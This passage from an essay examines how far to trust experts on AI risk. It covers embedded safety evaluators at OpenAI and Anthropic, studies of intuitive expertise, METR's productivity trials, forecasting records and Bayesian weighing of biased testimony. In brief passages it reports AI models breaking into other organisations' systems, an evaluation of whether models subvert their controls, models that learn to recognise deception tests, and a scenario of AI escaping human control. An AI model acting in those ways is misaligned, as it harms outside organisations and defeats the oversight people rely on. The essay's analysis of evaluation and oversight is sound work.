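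Critics also question whether nonprofit evaluators are independent. According to AFP, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubts that METR is, because it has ties to people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. He says its members are closely tied to the industry through their donors and through people who move between these organisations and AI companies. The head of one member organisation, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

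A former job at OpenAI does not show that an evaluator has softened a finding, and barring former employees would exclude many of the people who know how these companies work. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a stronger objection to the Forum's own independence standard, AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses pending job offers and that the standard cannot address the hope of future access. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if she has never worked in the industry.

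### Where the arrangements stand

Through early October, the companies and the evaluators argued about who would control publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

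Also in October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may be less willing to talk to an evaluator working alongside them.

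On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone could detect such attempts. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is due to start a six-week pilot in early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

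These organisations will see much more than a customer does, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request to see more. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The public therefore won't learn from the pilot what these unreleased models do, including the one that took part in the July breach.

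Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that nobody has access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But an employee with something awkward to report may not want assessors to ask, because the company would then know about the meeting.

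In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but concludes that the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Outsiders need an employee's access for that check more than for almost anything else.

Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. When it named Accenture, it said nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October it was still negotiating terms. By then METR was investigating the incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

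Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement. Transluce has promised to report what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Those passages will be the best place to start when the reports come out. If an OpenAI employee later dismisses Transluce's findings because Transluce never saw records that OpenAI refused to show it, the employee should raise that objection with OpenAI's management.

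## Whether experience produces better judgement about AI

An employee who has read every test result may still draw the wrong conclusion. Some kinds of practice greatly improve people's judgement, while others mostly make them more confident.

### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career on the mistakes it causes, while Klein had studied fire commanders, who often knew what to do without comparing any options. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that a hunch deserves trust only if the person works in an environment regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen next, and has had a good opportunity to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

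Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test did, though at first they could not explain how. By asking them about particular cases, researchers found clues that were not yet in the medical literature. Kahneman's early job did not meet the conditions. He assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt he got to know each one and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

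Other psychologists broadly accept this view. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions researchers can specify.

Debugging a training run meets the conditions fairly well. An engineer who changes something can soon see whether the loss, a running measure of the model's errors, has started to fall again, and many faults recur from one run to the next. An engineer who has repaired a hundred small runs has had her judgement corrected many times, but far less often on frontier models, because even a large company trains only a few.

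Her feedback can also mislead her. Kahneman and Klein call environments where this happens "wicked", a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease he had predicted. An engineer might make a similar mistake by training a model until it passes a test for deception. The better score may mean that the model has stopped deceiving people, or only that it has learned to recognise the test, and she will feel successful either way.

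Predicting next year's capabilities only partly meets the conditions. Scores on many tests have risen fairly steadily, which provides some regularity. But the result of a one-year forecast takes a year to arrive, so an engineer with a decade in the field has had about ten chances to learn from the results, while the technology kept changing. Simple statistical rules often do better than people when the clues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals with such rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65. A trend line through past test scores may therefore be a better guide than an engineer's hunch, at least until companies change how they train their models.

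Nobody has had feedback on their estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasts are made, to a good approximation, in a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. A catastrophe caused by AI would depend on governments and companies as well as on engineering, so forecasts of one probably belong in much the same category. Engineers can learn how safeguards fail from smaller failures, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, but not how often such a failure would lead to mass deaths.

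The risk could still be large. Kahneman and Klein's conditions give a reason to distrust anyone's intuition about its size, including the intuition that there is nothing to worry about. The conditions do not apply to an argument whose steps other people can check.

Many professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman thinks this unevenness is one cause of overconfidence, because people who succeed at one task apply the same knowledge to another. An engineer who is usually right about why a training run failed may feel just as sure about what AI will do in 2035. People cannot reliably tell a skilled hunch from an unskilled one by how it feels, so she cannot use her confidence to judge whether she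 has moved beyond her expertise.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

The nonprofit METR has tested how well experienced programmers judge AI's effect on their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

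The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and versions of Anthropic's Claude that were among the best models available in the first half of 2025.

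Before they started, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time a job took by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20 per cent. Jobs actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The estimate is rough because there were so few programmers, and the confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent longer.

Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The machine-learning experts predicted a time saving of 38 per cent and the economists 39 per cent. Both groups were further from the actual result than the programmers, so knowing about machine learning evidently did not help much. The published averages do not separate the machine-learning experts who worked at frontier companies from those at universities, so the trial can't show whether experience of building models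 would have helped.

The programmers were better at judging how long a job would take. Jobs they expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual time. They also had some idea of where AI would be useful, since it did not slow them down on the jobs where they had predicted the largest savings. Feedback may explain why they could judge the length of a job but not the overall effect of AI. A programmer finds out how long every job takes, but does each job only once, either with AI or without it, and so cannot compare the two times.

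Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their result. These programmers knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and their projects were old, huge and had strict quality standards. AI could easily have saved time on a new or unfamiliar project.

The trial tested how well people judged their own productivity, not how well they judged AI's dangers. A programmer who wrongly believes that AI saved her an hour may still be right about whether it is dangerous. But the result does weaken the common assumption that people who use a tool every day must know how much it helps them.

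METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR called the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers would no longer join a study that made them do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those it surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task.

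These problems probably hid some of the benefit, and METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. The 2025 trial is no longer proof that AI slows programmers down, but it remains important because it compared programmers' beliefs about their speed with measured times. In May, METR (2026) said it knew of no other study that had both surveyed and measured the same people on the same question.

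METR made that remark when it published a survey of 349 technical workers. The typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast and multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR is inclined to think that the earlier trial taught them to distrust their impressions, but it also considers that they may now distrust them too much, or may do different work. If METR is right, its staff resemble MacKenzie's missile engineers, who doubted the figures they had helped to produce.

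Seven people made the largest claims, reporting at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. It advises AI companies that run such surveys to ask managers, or people who study productivity, before they ask the engineers who do the work. The survey's results warrant some caution, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

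### Specialists against superforecasters

Forecasts test judgement about AI more directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 89 superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Few of the superforecasters specialised in these subjects. The participants exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups' views on AI hardly converged. The Institute scored the earliest questions in 2025.

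| Question | AI specialists | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | Not yet known |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | Not yet known |
| Year in which an AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 | 2035 | 2025 |
| Average probability given to the actual results on four measures of AI progress | 24.6% | 9.7% | – |

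Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but the specialists gave the actual results more than twice the probability that the other group did. This is some evidence that knowledge of the field helps people predict progress over the next few years. The evidence is not strong, because there were only four measures and AI did better than expected on all of them. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have scored well, even if they knew nothing about AI.

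Across all subjects in the tournament, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions the Institute could score. The most accurate participants disagreed about the long-term danger, so the scores don't show whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is nearer the truth. The AI specialists also qualified through their knowledge of AI or its risks, which a person can have without having trained a model.

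In 2025 the Institute also set up a standing panel of several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, whose forecasts it compares with those of superforecasters. In the first rounds, forecasts by people from the industry did not differ systematically from those of the other experts. When the experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected faster progress. Most experts still expected much slower progress than the heads of the frontier companies.

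The panel is about as close as anyone has come to comparing industry staff with other forecasters. But the industry group includes more than the few people who train frontier models, and most of the questions are about future years. The results so far show whether the groups agree, but it will take time to find out which is more accurate.

### Insiders' forecasts with dates attached

Some insiders have made forecasts that anyone can now check. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Both forecasts were wrong for programming in general.

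In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90 per cent figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Outsiders could not check this, and his original forecast had not been limited to those companies. METR mentioned in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 4 per cent of the changes on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The true share for AI was higher, because that figure leaves out other companies' tools and presumably any AI-written code that people submitted under their own names. Amodei was right that AI's share would rise, as METR found when it had trouble recruiting programmers who would work without AI.

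*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and escape human control. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. The predictions that made the scenario famous are about years after 2025, but in early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 itself. They estimated that progress on the things they had predicted numerically was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. They were grading their own work, but they had published the predictions in advance and in detail.

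It is hard to say how much Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI helped his forecasting. One of his co-authors, Eli Lifland, was known for his record in forecasting contests, not for building models. Kokotajlo published his most admired forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before he joined the company. In it he anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He must have been good at forecasting before he had any inside information.

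Experienced builders have also been wrong about particular AI abilities. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who was then working part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. Hinton knew as much as anyone about how computers recognise images, but radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. He later said that he had spoken too broadly.

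Yann LeCun made the opposite mistake. In January 2022 he said that a model trained only on text, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object resting on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. By the spring of 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly, though LeCun may still be right that these systems lack a proper understanding of the physical world.

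These forecasts became well known partly because they were very confident, so they cannot show how accurate insiders usually are. Measuring that would require someone to collect forecasts from company staff and outsiders on the same questions, with dates and probabilities, and publish all of them.

### What AI researchers believe, and what they have read

Surveying many researchers avoids the problem of famous forecasts. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 per cent or more.

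The wording also affected the median, which rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that the disaster would come from people's inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. The group's answers were therefore inconsistent, although no single researcher need have contradicted himself, because different people answered the two versions.

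Wording also changed the dates researchers gave in the survey. One group gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group, answering about every occupation instead of every task, gave 2116. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone chose to use them. If researchers had a reliable sense of how fast the field was moving, a change of wording should not have shifted their answer by 69 years.

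Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed had published papers but probably never trained a frontier model, and people who have might give more consistent answers. Still, the results show that years of technical work on AI are not enough to give a group a consistent view of AI's long-term risks.

Many researchers also haven't studied the arguments about those risks. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, a basic idea in the safety literature. It means that AI systems with very different goals would find some of the same steps useful, such as preventing anyone from switching them off. The experts who knew least about ideas like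 this were the least worried, although 78 per cent of the whole group agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field's survey was small and cannot show whether reading the safety literature makes people worry or worried people are more inclined to read it. The literature could also be wrong, in which case ignoring it would not harm a researcher's judgement. But when an engineer dismisses the danger, it is worth asking whether she has encountered the main arguments for it. If she has never heard of instrumental convergence, her experience may give her a good reason to reject the idea, but she has not yet used that experience to assess it.

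### Do bad predictions discredit experts altogether?

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi draws a much broader conclusion from experts' failures. *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?* (Mizrahi, 2019) restates the argument, first made in 2013, that Walton rejected. Mizrahi argues that an appeal to an expert is weak unless the expert's judgement makes a claim significantly more likely to be true, and that studies of experts, including Tetlock's, suggest it does not. On this view, an engineer's word alone is weak evidence that a model is safe or that it is dangerous.

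Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, replies that much of this evidence concerns predictions, which are riskier than other statements because they go beyond what anyone yet knows. A historian who can't predict the next war may still be reliable about when the last one ended. Even if experts predict no better than chance, it doesn't follow that their other statements are equally unreliable.

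Seidel also objects that nearly all of Mizrahi's studies come from politics, medicine, psychology and economics. In economics, and probably in the other three, many causes interact in complicated ways. Experts might do badly there and well in physics or chemistry. They might even do well in some complicated fields, such as Chinese football. To predict who will win a match, Seidel would rather ask the national team's coach than toss a coin, because the coach knows which club has spent money on better players.

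A quicker reply is that people who do no better than chance are not really experts. Seidel sees some sense in this but is wary of it, because it would protect experts from any evidence against them. Mizrahi rejects it for the same reason, comparing it to a man who claims no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, when shown one who has, answers that he can't be a true Scotsman.

The weakest step in Mizrahi's argument is the claim that novices can only guess, and so have an even chance of being right. It answers an objection Mizrahi attributes to David Botting, that an expert who does no better than a novice may still do better than chance. But Tetlock's newspaper readers knew something about politics, so they were not only guessing. And a guess has an even chance only if there are two equally likely answers. If a training run could have failed for any of twenty equally likely reasons, a guesser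 would find the right one about once in twenty attempts, and an engineer who found it half the time would be extremely useful.

Mizrahi's argument, then, is strongest against predictions about what AI will do in ten or twenty years, and weakest against an engineer's account of what her model did last week. Interviewers often ask the same person for both. A listener who has just heard a precise and accurate account of a test may not notice that the speaker has much less evidence for the next answer, about 2040.

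Seidel does agree with Mizrahi that people should study how often experts are right, and says such studies give a layperson decisive evidence about whom to trust. Few such studies exist for AI.

### Where experience has been shown to help

The best evidence that practice improves judgement comes from work with quick, clear feedback, and most of it is from people outside AI, such as nurses, firefighters and chess players. Debugging is similar enough to such work that an experienced engineer very probably does it better than a beginner, though this still needs a trial in which both diagnose the same failed training runs. There is less direct evidence from AI. The programmers in METR's trial could tell which jobs would take longest, and the specialists in the 2022 tournament were less surprised than the superforecasters by the next three years of progress. None of the studies shows that people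 who build AI, or any other group, are better at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Engineers may still know a lot about how a catastrophe could begin. The premortem, an exercise that Klein devised and Kahneman also recommends, brings out doubts that people tend to keep to themselves once their organisation has committed to a plan. Before carrying out the plan, team members imagine that it has ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. A facilitator then asks each person in turn for their reasons, starting with the leader.

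If a company did this before releasing a model, its engineers might write that nobody reads the alerts at weekends, or that one safeguard works only if somebody remembers to switch it on. They would know these things from experience, but a regulator who had never trained a model could check each one without having to decide whether to believe any engineer's estimate of the chance of disaster.

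## Weighing testimony: competence, interests and disagreement among experts

A regulator can check for herself whether anyone reads a system's alerts at weekends, but she often can't check whether the whole system is safe, and has to decide how far to believe an engineer who says it is. That depends on how well he can tell safe systems from dangerous ones, and on whether he would admit it if he thought this one was dangerous.

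### What an expert's word is worth

Hahn, Harris and Corner's *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) combines these considerations using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief after new evidence. The rule is simplest with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20 per cent chance is 20 divided by 80, or odds of 0.25.

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

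likelihood ratio = P(report | claim is true) ÷ P(report | claim is false)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a dog barks equally at burglars and postmen, its barking has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind about which of the two is at the door.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is safe to release, and one of its builders tells her it is safe. If he is competent and has nothing to gain, he might say this about 90 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. His statement is then nine times as likely if the system is safe, so the odds that it is safe rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a chance of about 69 per cent.

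Now suppose he owns shares in the company, and she thinks there is an even chance that he would say "safe" whatever the truth. If the system is safe, the probability that he says so is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The ratio falls to about 1.7 and her final estimate to about 30 per cent. She would learn more from a disinterested person who has never built a model, even if that person's judgement gives a ratio of only 3.

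| What the regulator hears | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is safe, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A disinterested builder says "safe" | 9 | 69% |
| A disinterested non-builder says "safe" | 3 | 43% |
| A builder with shares says "safe" | 1.7 | 30% |
| A builder with shares says "not safe" | 9, against safety | 3% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often builders are right about such things. But they show how competence and honesty trade off. With these figures, the builder's "safe" is stronger evidence than the non-builder's only if there is less than about a 23 per cent chance that he would say it regardless.

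Greater competence cannot make up for serious doubt about his honesty. Even if he never made a mistake, an even chance that he would say "safe" whatever the truth would limit the ratio to 2 and her estimate to 33 per cent. Hahn and colleagues describe the same limit on how far evidence from a partly reliable source can change a belief, however strong that evidence is. A company therefore cannot resolve doubts about its engineers' motives by listing their years of experience.

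The last row of the table shows why a warning against the speaker's own interest deserves so much attention. If he had decided to say "safe" regardless, he would not have given a warning, so the warning must have come from what he knows. The probability that he warns is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if the system is unsafe and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if it is safe. The ratio is 9, the same as if he owned no shares.

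The warning keeps its full ratio of 9 only if he has no other reason to give one. Suppose he has also quarrelled with his manager. The regulator now thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he would warn her whatever the truth, and a 40 per cent chance that he would say "safe" whatever the truth. The ratio falls to about 3.7. She should still take the warning seriously, but she needs to find out about the quarrel.

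Even the shareholder's "safe" has a ratio above 1, so it is weak evidence of safety. Anyone who becomes more worried on hearing it must think he is more likely to say "safe" about a dangerous system than about a safe one, which is a much stronger accusation than bias.

What an expert leaves out can also be evidence. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a reference letter for a university applicant that says only that James is punctual and polite. If the writer was in a position to know his academic work, the letter should make the reader think less of him, because the writer would presumably have mentioned his ability if he had any. The same letter from someone who barely knew him would mean little. Similarly, if a regulator asks a builder whether his system is safe and he praises its documentation, she should ask again.

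### Do people reason this way?

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people intuitively weigh sources like this by giving 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which one person tried to convince another. In one, a man says that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. Some students read that there had been fifty experiments and others that there had been one, and the man had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students gave higher ratings for more experiments and for the better source, and the two together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. Bayes' theorem predicts this, because it multiplies the effects.

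In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates said how strongly they believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would give them energy, before and after reading one of three messages about it. The strongest message cited laboratory tests, a weaker one quoted athletes, and the weakest was about bubbles. Each came from either a consumer watchdog or a circular email. The source significantly affected belief only when the message quoted athletes.

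This suggests that people care most about who is speaking when the reasons are of middling strength. It isn't clear that they should have trusted the laboratory tests in the email, since anyone can invent a test result. The experiment is also a lenient test of the theory, because Bayes' theorem allows source and message to interact in either direction, depending on how strong the message is.

Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, ran a stricter test of the Bayesian account. They studied the argument that something is bad because Hitler favoured it, and used participants' own stated probabilities to calculate what they ought to conclude. The results supported the account. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, turned the scheme for arguments from expert opinion into a model with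 separate quantities for expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, people's ratings were broadly consistent with the model.

People therefore seem to combine their beliefs about a speaker in roughly the right way, but those beliefs may be wrong. A listener who badly overrates an engineer's honesty can combine their beliefs perfectly and still reach a bad conclusion.

### Learning whom to trust from what they say

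A surprising statement should also affect how much a listener trusts the speaker. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) imagine that Anna, who thinks vaccines do not cause autism, sees a distant acquaintance claim that they do. She should become slightly less sure of her view if she had thought him reliable, and she should also now consider him less reliable.

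The regulator can make the same adjustment. She began with an even chance that the builder was speaking from the evidence. After he says "safe", that chance falls to about 21 per cent, because she thought the system was probably unsafe and a biased man would have said "safe" anyway. A colleague who trusted the builder equally at first, but began with an 80 per cent chance that the system was safe, would now put the chance that he was speaking from the evidence at about 43 per cent. The same testimony therefore leaves them disagreeing about the builder as well as the system.

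Worryingly, two people who disagree about AI risk could both reason correctly and still come to distrust each other's experts just by listening to them. Merdes and colleagues compare two models of how a listener judges a source's reliability from what it reports. In one, an unreliable source answers at random, perhaps leaning towards one answer. The other also allows for sources that are systematically wrong, so a listener may start to treat everything someone says as evidence for its opposite. After running simulations, Merdes and colleagues argue that neither model solves the basic problem of working out an unknown source's reliability from its reports. A regulator assessing an AI builder's testimony therefore needs some other information about the builder, and financial interests are often the easiest to find.

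### How much interests distort

The best evidence on how large these effects can be comes from medicine. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs by Mark Friedberg and colleagues. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

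If both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were right, company sponsorship removed nearly seven-eighths of the unfavourable findings. If owning shares biased a builder as strongly, his statement that a system is safe would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, and would raise the regulator's estimate that it is safe only from 20 to 22 per cent. But companies may mainly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, and part of the gap between the two groups would then remain even if every researcher were honest.

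In 2017 a larger review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled many such comparisons and found a smaller effect. Studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer sponsored them. The usual checks for flaws in method did not explain the difference. It may come from choices that those checks do not cover, such as which rival treatment to compare a drug with. An AI company makes similar choices when it decides which safety tests to run and which results to publish, so a reader who finds nothing wrong with the published tests has not ruled out this kind of bias.

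No comparable figures exist for AI, and the medical ones may not apply to it because they describe written studies. Much of the testimony about AI risk consists of interviews and posts, which are usually not reviewed.

### Whose interests, and in which direction?

Employees of frontier companies often own shares in them, and their future careers may depend on staying on good terms with the industry. This gives them a reason to say the products are safe. But investors may also be impressed to hear that a company's technology could soon transform or even threaten the world, so a warning about superhuman AI in ten years is not clearly against the company's interest. There is a much stronger case for giving the full ratio to an admission that the company's current model failed a particular test last week, because that clearly goes against its interest.

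Companies can also use money to discourage former employees from criticising them. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Until then, the public could learn little from a former employee's silence.

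Rival firms have reasons to spread doubt about one another. A company that gives its models away may call licensing a plot by companies that sell theirs. Those companies may sincerely believe in licensing, but they would also benefit from rules that free models could not meet. A company's statements about its own model's faults usually deserve more weight than its statements about a competitor's.

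Safety organisations depend on donors, many of whom give because they think the danger is grave. A researcher at such an organisation who concludes that the danger is small weakens the case for funding her own job. Goldman describes how a whole research community can habitually exaggerate the strength of its findings to outsiders because it competes with other fields for money and recognition. That could happen among safety researchers, and equally among company scientists who need ever larger computing budgets.

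Independent commentators have interests too, such as selling books that predict disaster or mock those predictions. Goldman mentions the expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire, who must testify strongly in one trial to be hired for the next. A consultant who advises nervous companies on AI risk, or reassures them about it, is in a similar position. But a speaking fee is trivial next to a large holding of shares in a frontier company. Someone who has said the same thing in public for twenty years may care more about their reputation than about money.

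Listing experts' interests achieves little when all of them have some. Goldman thinks interests help a layperson choose between two experts when those interests really differ, as when one expert has a reason to lie and the other does not. If both are compromised, it may help to find out whether the opinion or the interest came first. Someone who warned about AI for years and then took a job at a safety organisation probably did not adopt the opinion for the salary, though the salary may now make the opinion harder to give up.

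Walton uses the term "circumstantial" for the charge that a speaker's conduct is inconsistent with his views. This charge does not show that the speaker's interests affected his judgement. An engineer who thinks AI is dangerous may work at an AI company because he believes he can make it safer from inside. If he owns shares in the company, that is a reason to discount his reassurances, but not his warnings.

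### Who joins a company, and who leaves

Even if people inside a frontier company are honest and their salaries don't affect what they think, their views could still be very different from those of other equally qualified people, because they chose to work there.

LeCun's remark that the people who fear AGI are rarely the people who build AI could be true solely because worried engineers are less likely to join AI companies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 engineers who can train frontier models, half think it reckless to do so. If 40 per cent of the unworried engineers join a frontier company but only 10 per cent of the worried ones do, the companies will employ 200 unworried engineers and 50 worried ones. A survey of these employees would find that 80 per cent were unworried. Nobody in this example changed their mind, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the survey that building AI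 teaches people not to fear it.

Selection can also work the other way. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with a stated focus on safety, and people who worry about AI may prefer to work there. If its staff are more worried than other engineers, they may have become so because of what they saw at work, or they may have been worried before they joined.

Departures make it harder to judge what an organisation's experts think about the risk. If worried employees resign from AI companies more often than others, those who stay will seem calmer each year. The public hears mostly from people who left in alarm, because an engineer who leaves to start a software business seldom publishes a letter saying she saw nothing frightening. Safety organisations probably have the same problem in reverse. A researcher who decides the risk is exaggerated may move to another field, which makes her former colleagues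 seem more united.

A survey that asked the same people before they joined a company and again two years later would be more informative. If most of those who joined unworried had become worried, or the reverse, the work would be a more likely explanation, though colleagues can also change a person's mind. Without such a survey, a listener can ask an engineer what she believed before she took the job and what she saw there that changed or confirmed her view. If she names a particular test or incident, the listener can look into it.

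Goldman points out another problem with selection, which feminist philosophers of science have emphasised. A community that leaves out certain points of view may fail to collect some kinds of evidence, or to see why that evidence matters. If nearly everyone who thinks a certain test is essential has declined to work for the company, perhaps nobody there will think of running it.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

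Goldman asks how someone who can't judge a subject for herself can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about it. *Blind* trust is not her only choice, in his view, because facts about speakers can matter a great deal. He imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. It would be reasonable to believe the descriptions until he opened his eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might have:

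1. the arguments that each expert gives for his own view and against the other's;
2. whether other experts agree with one of them;
3. what people qualified to assess experts think of them, including any formal credentials;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their past record of being right.

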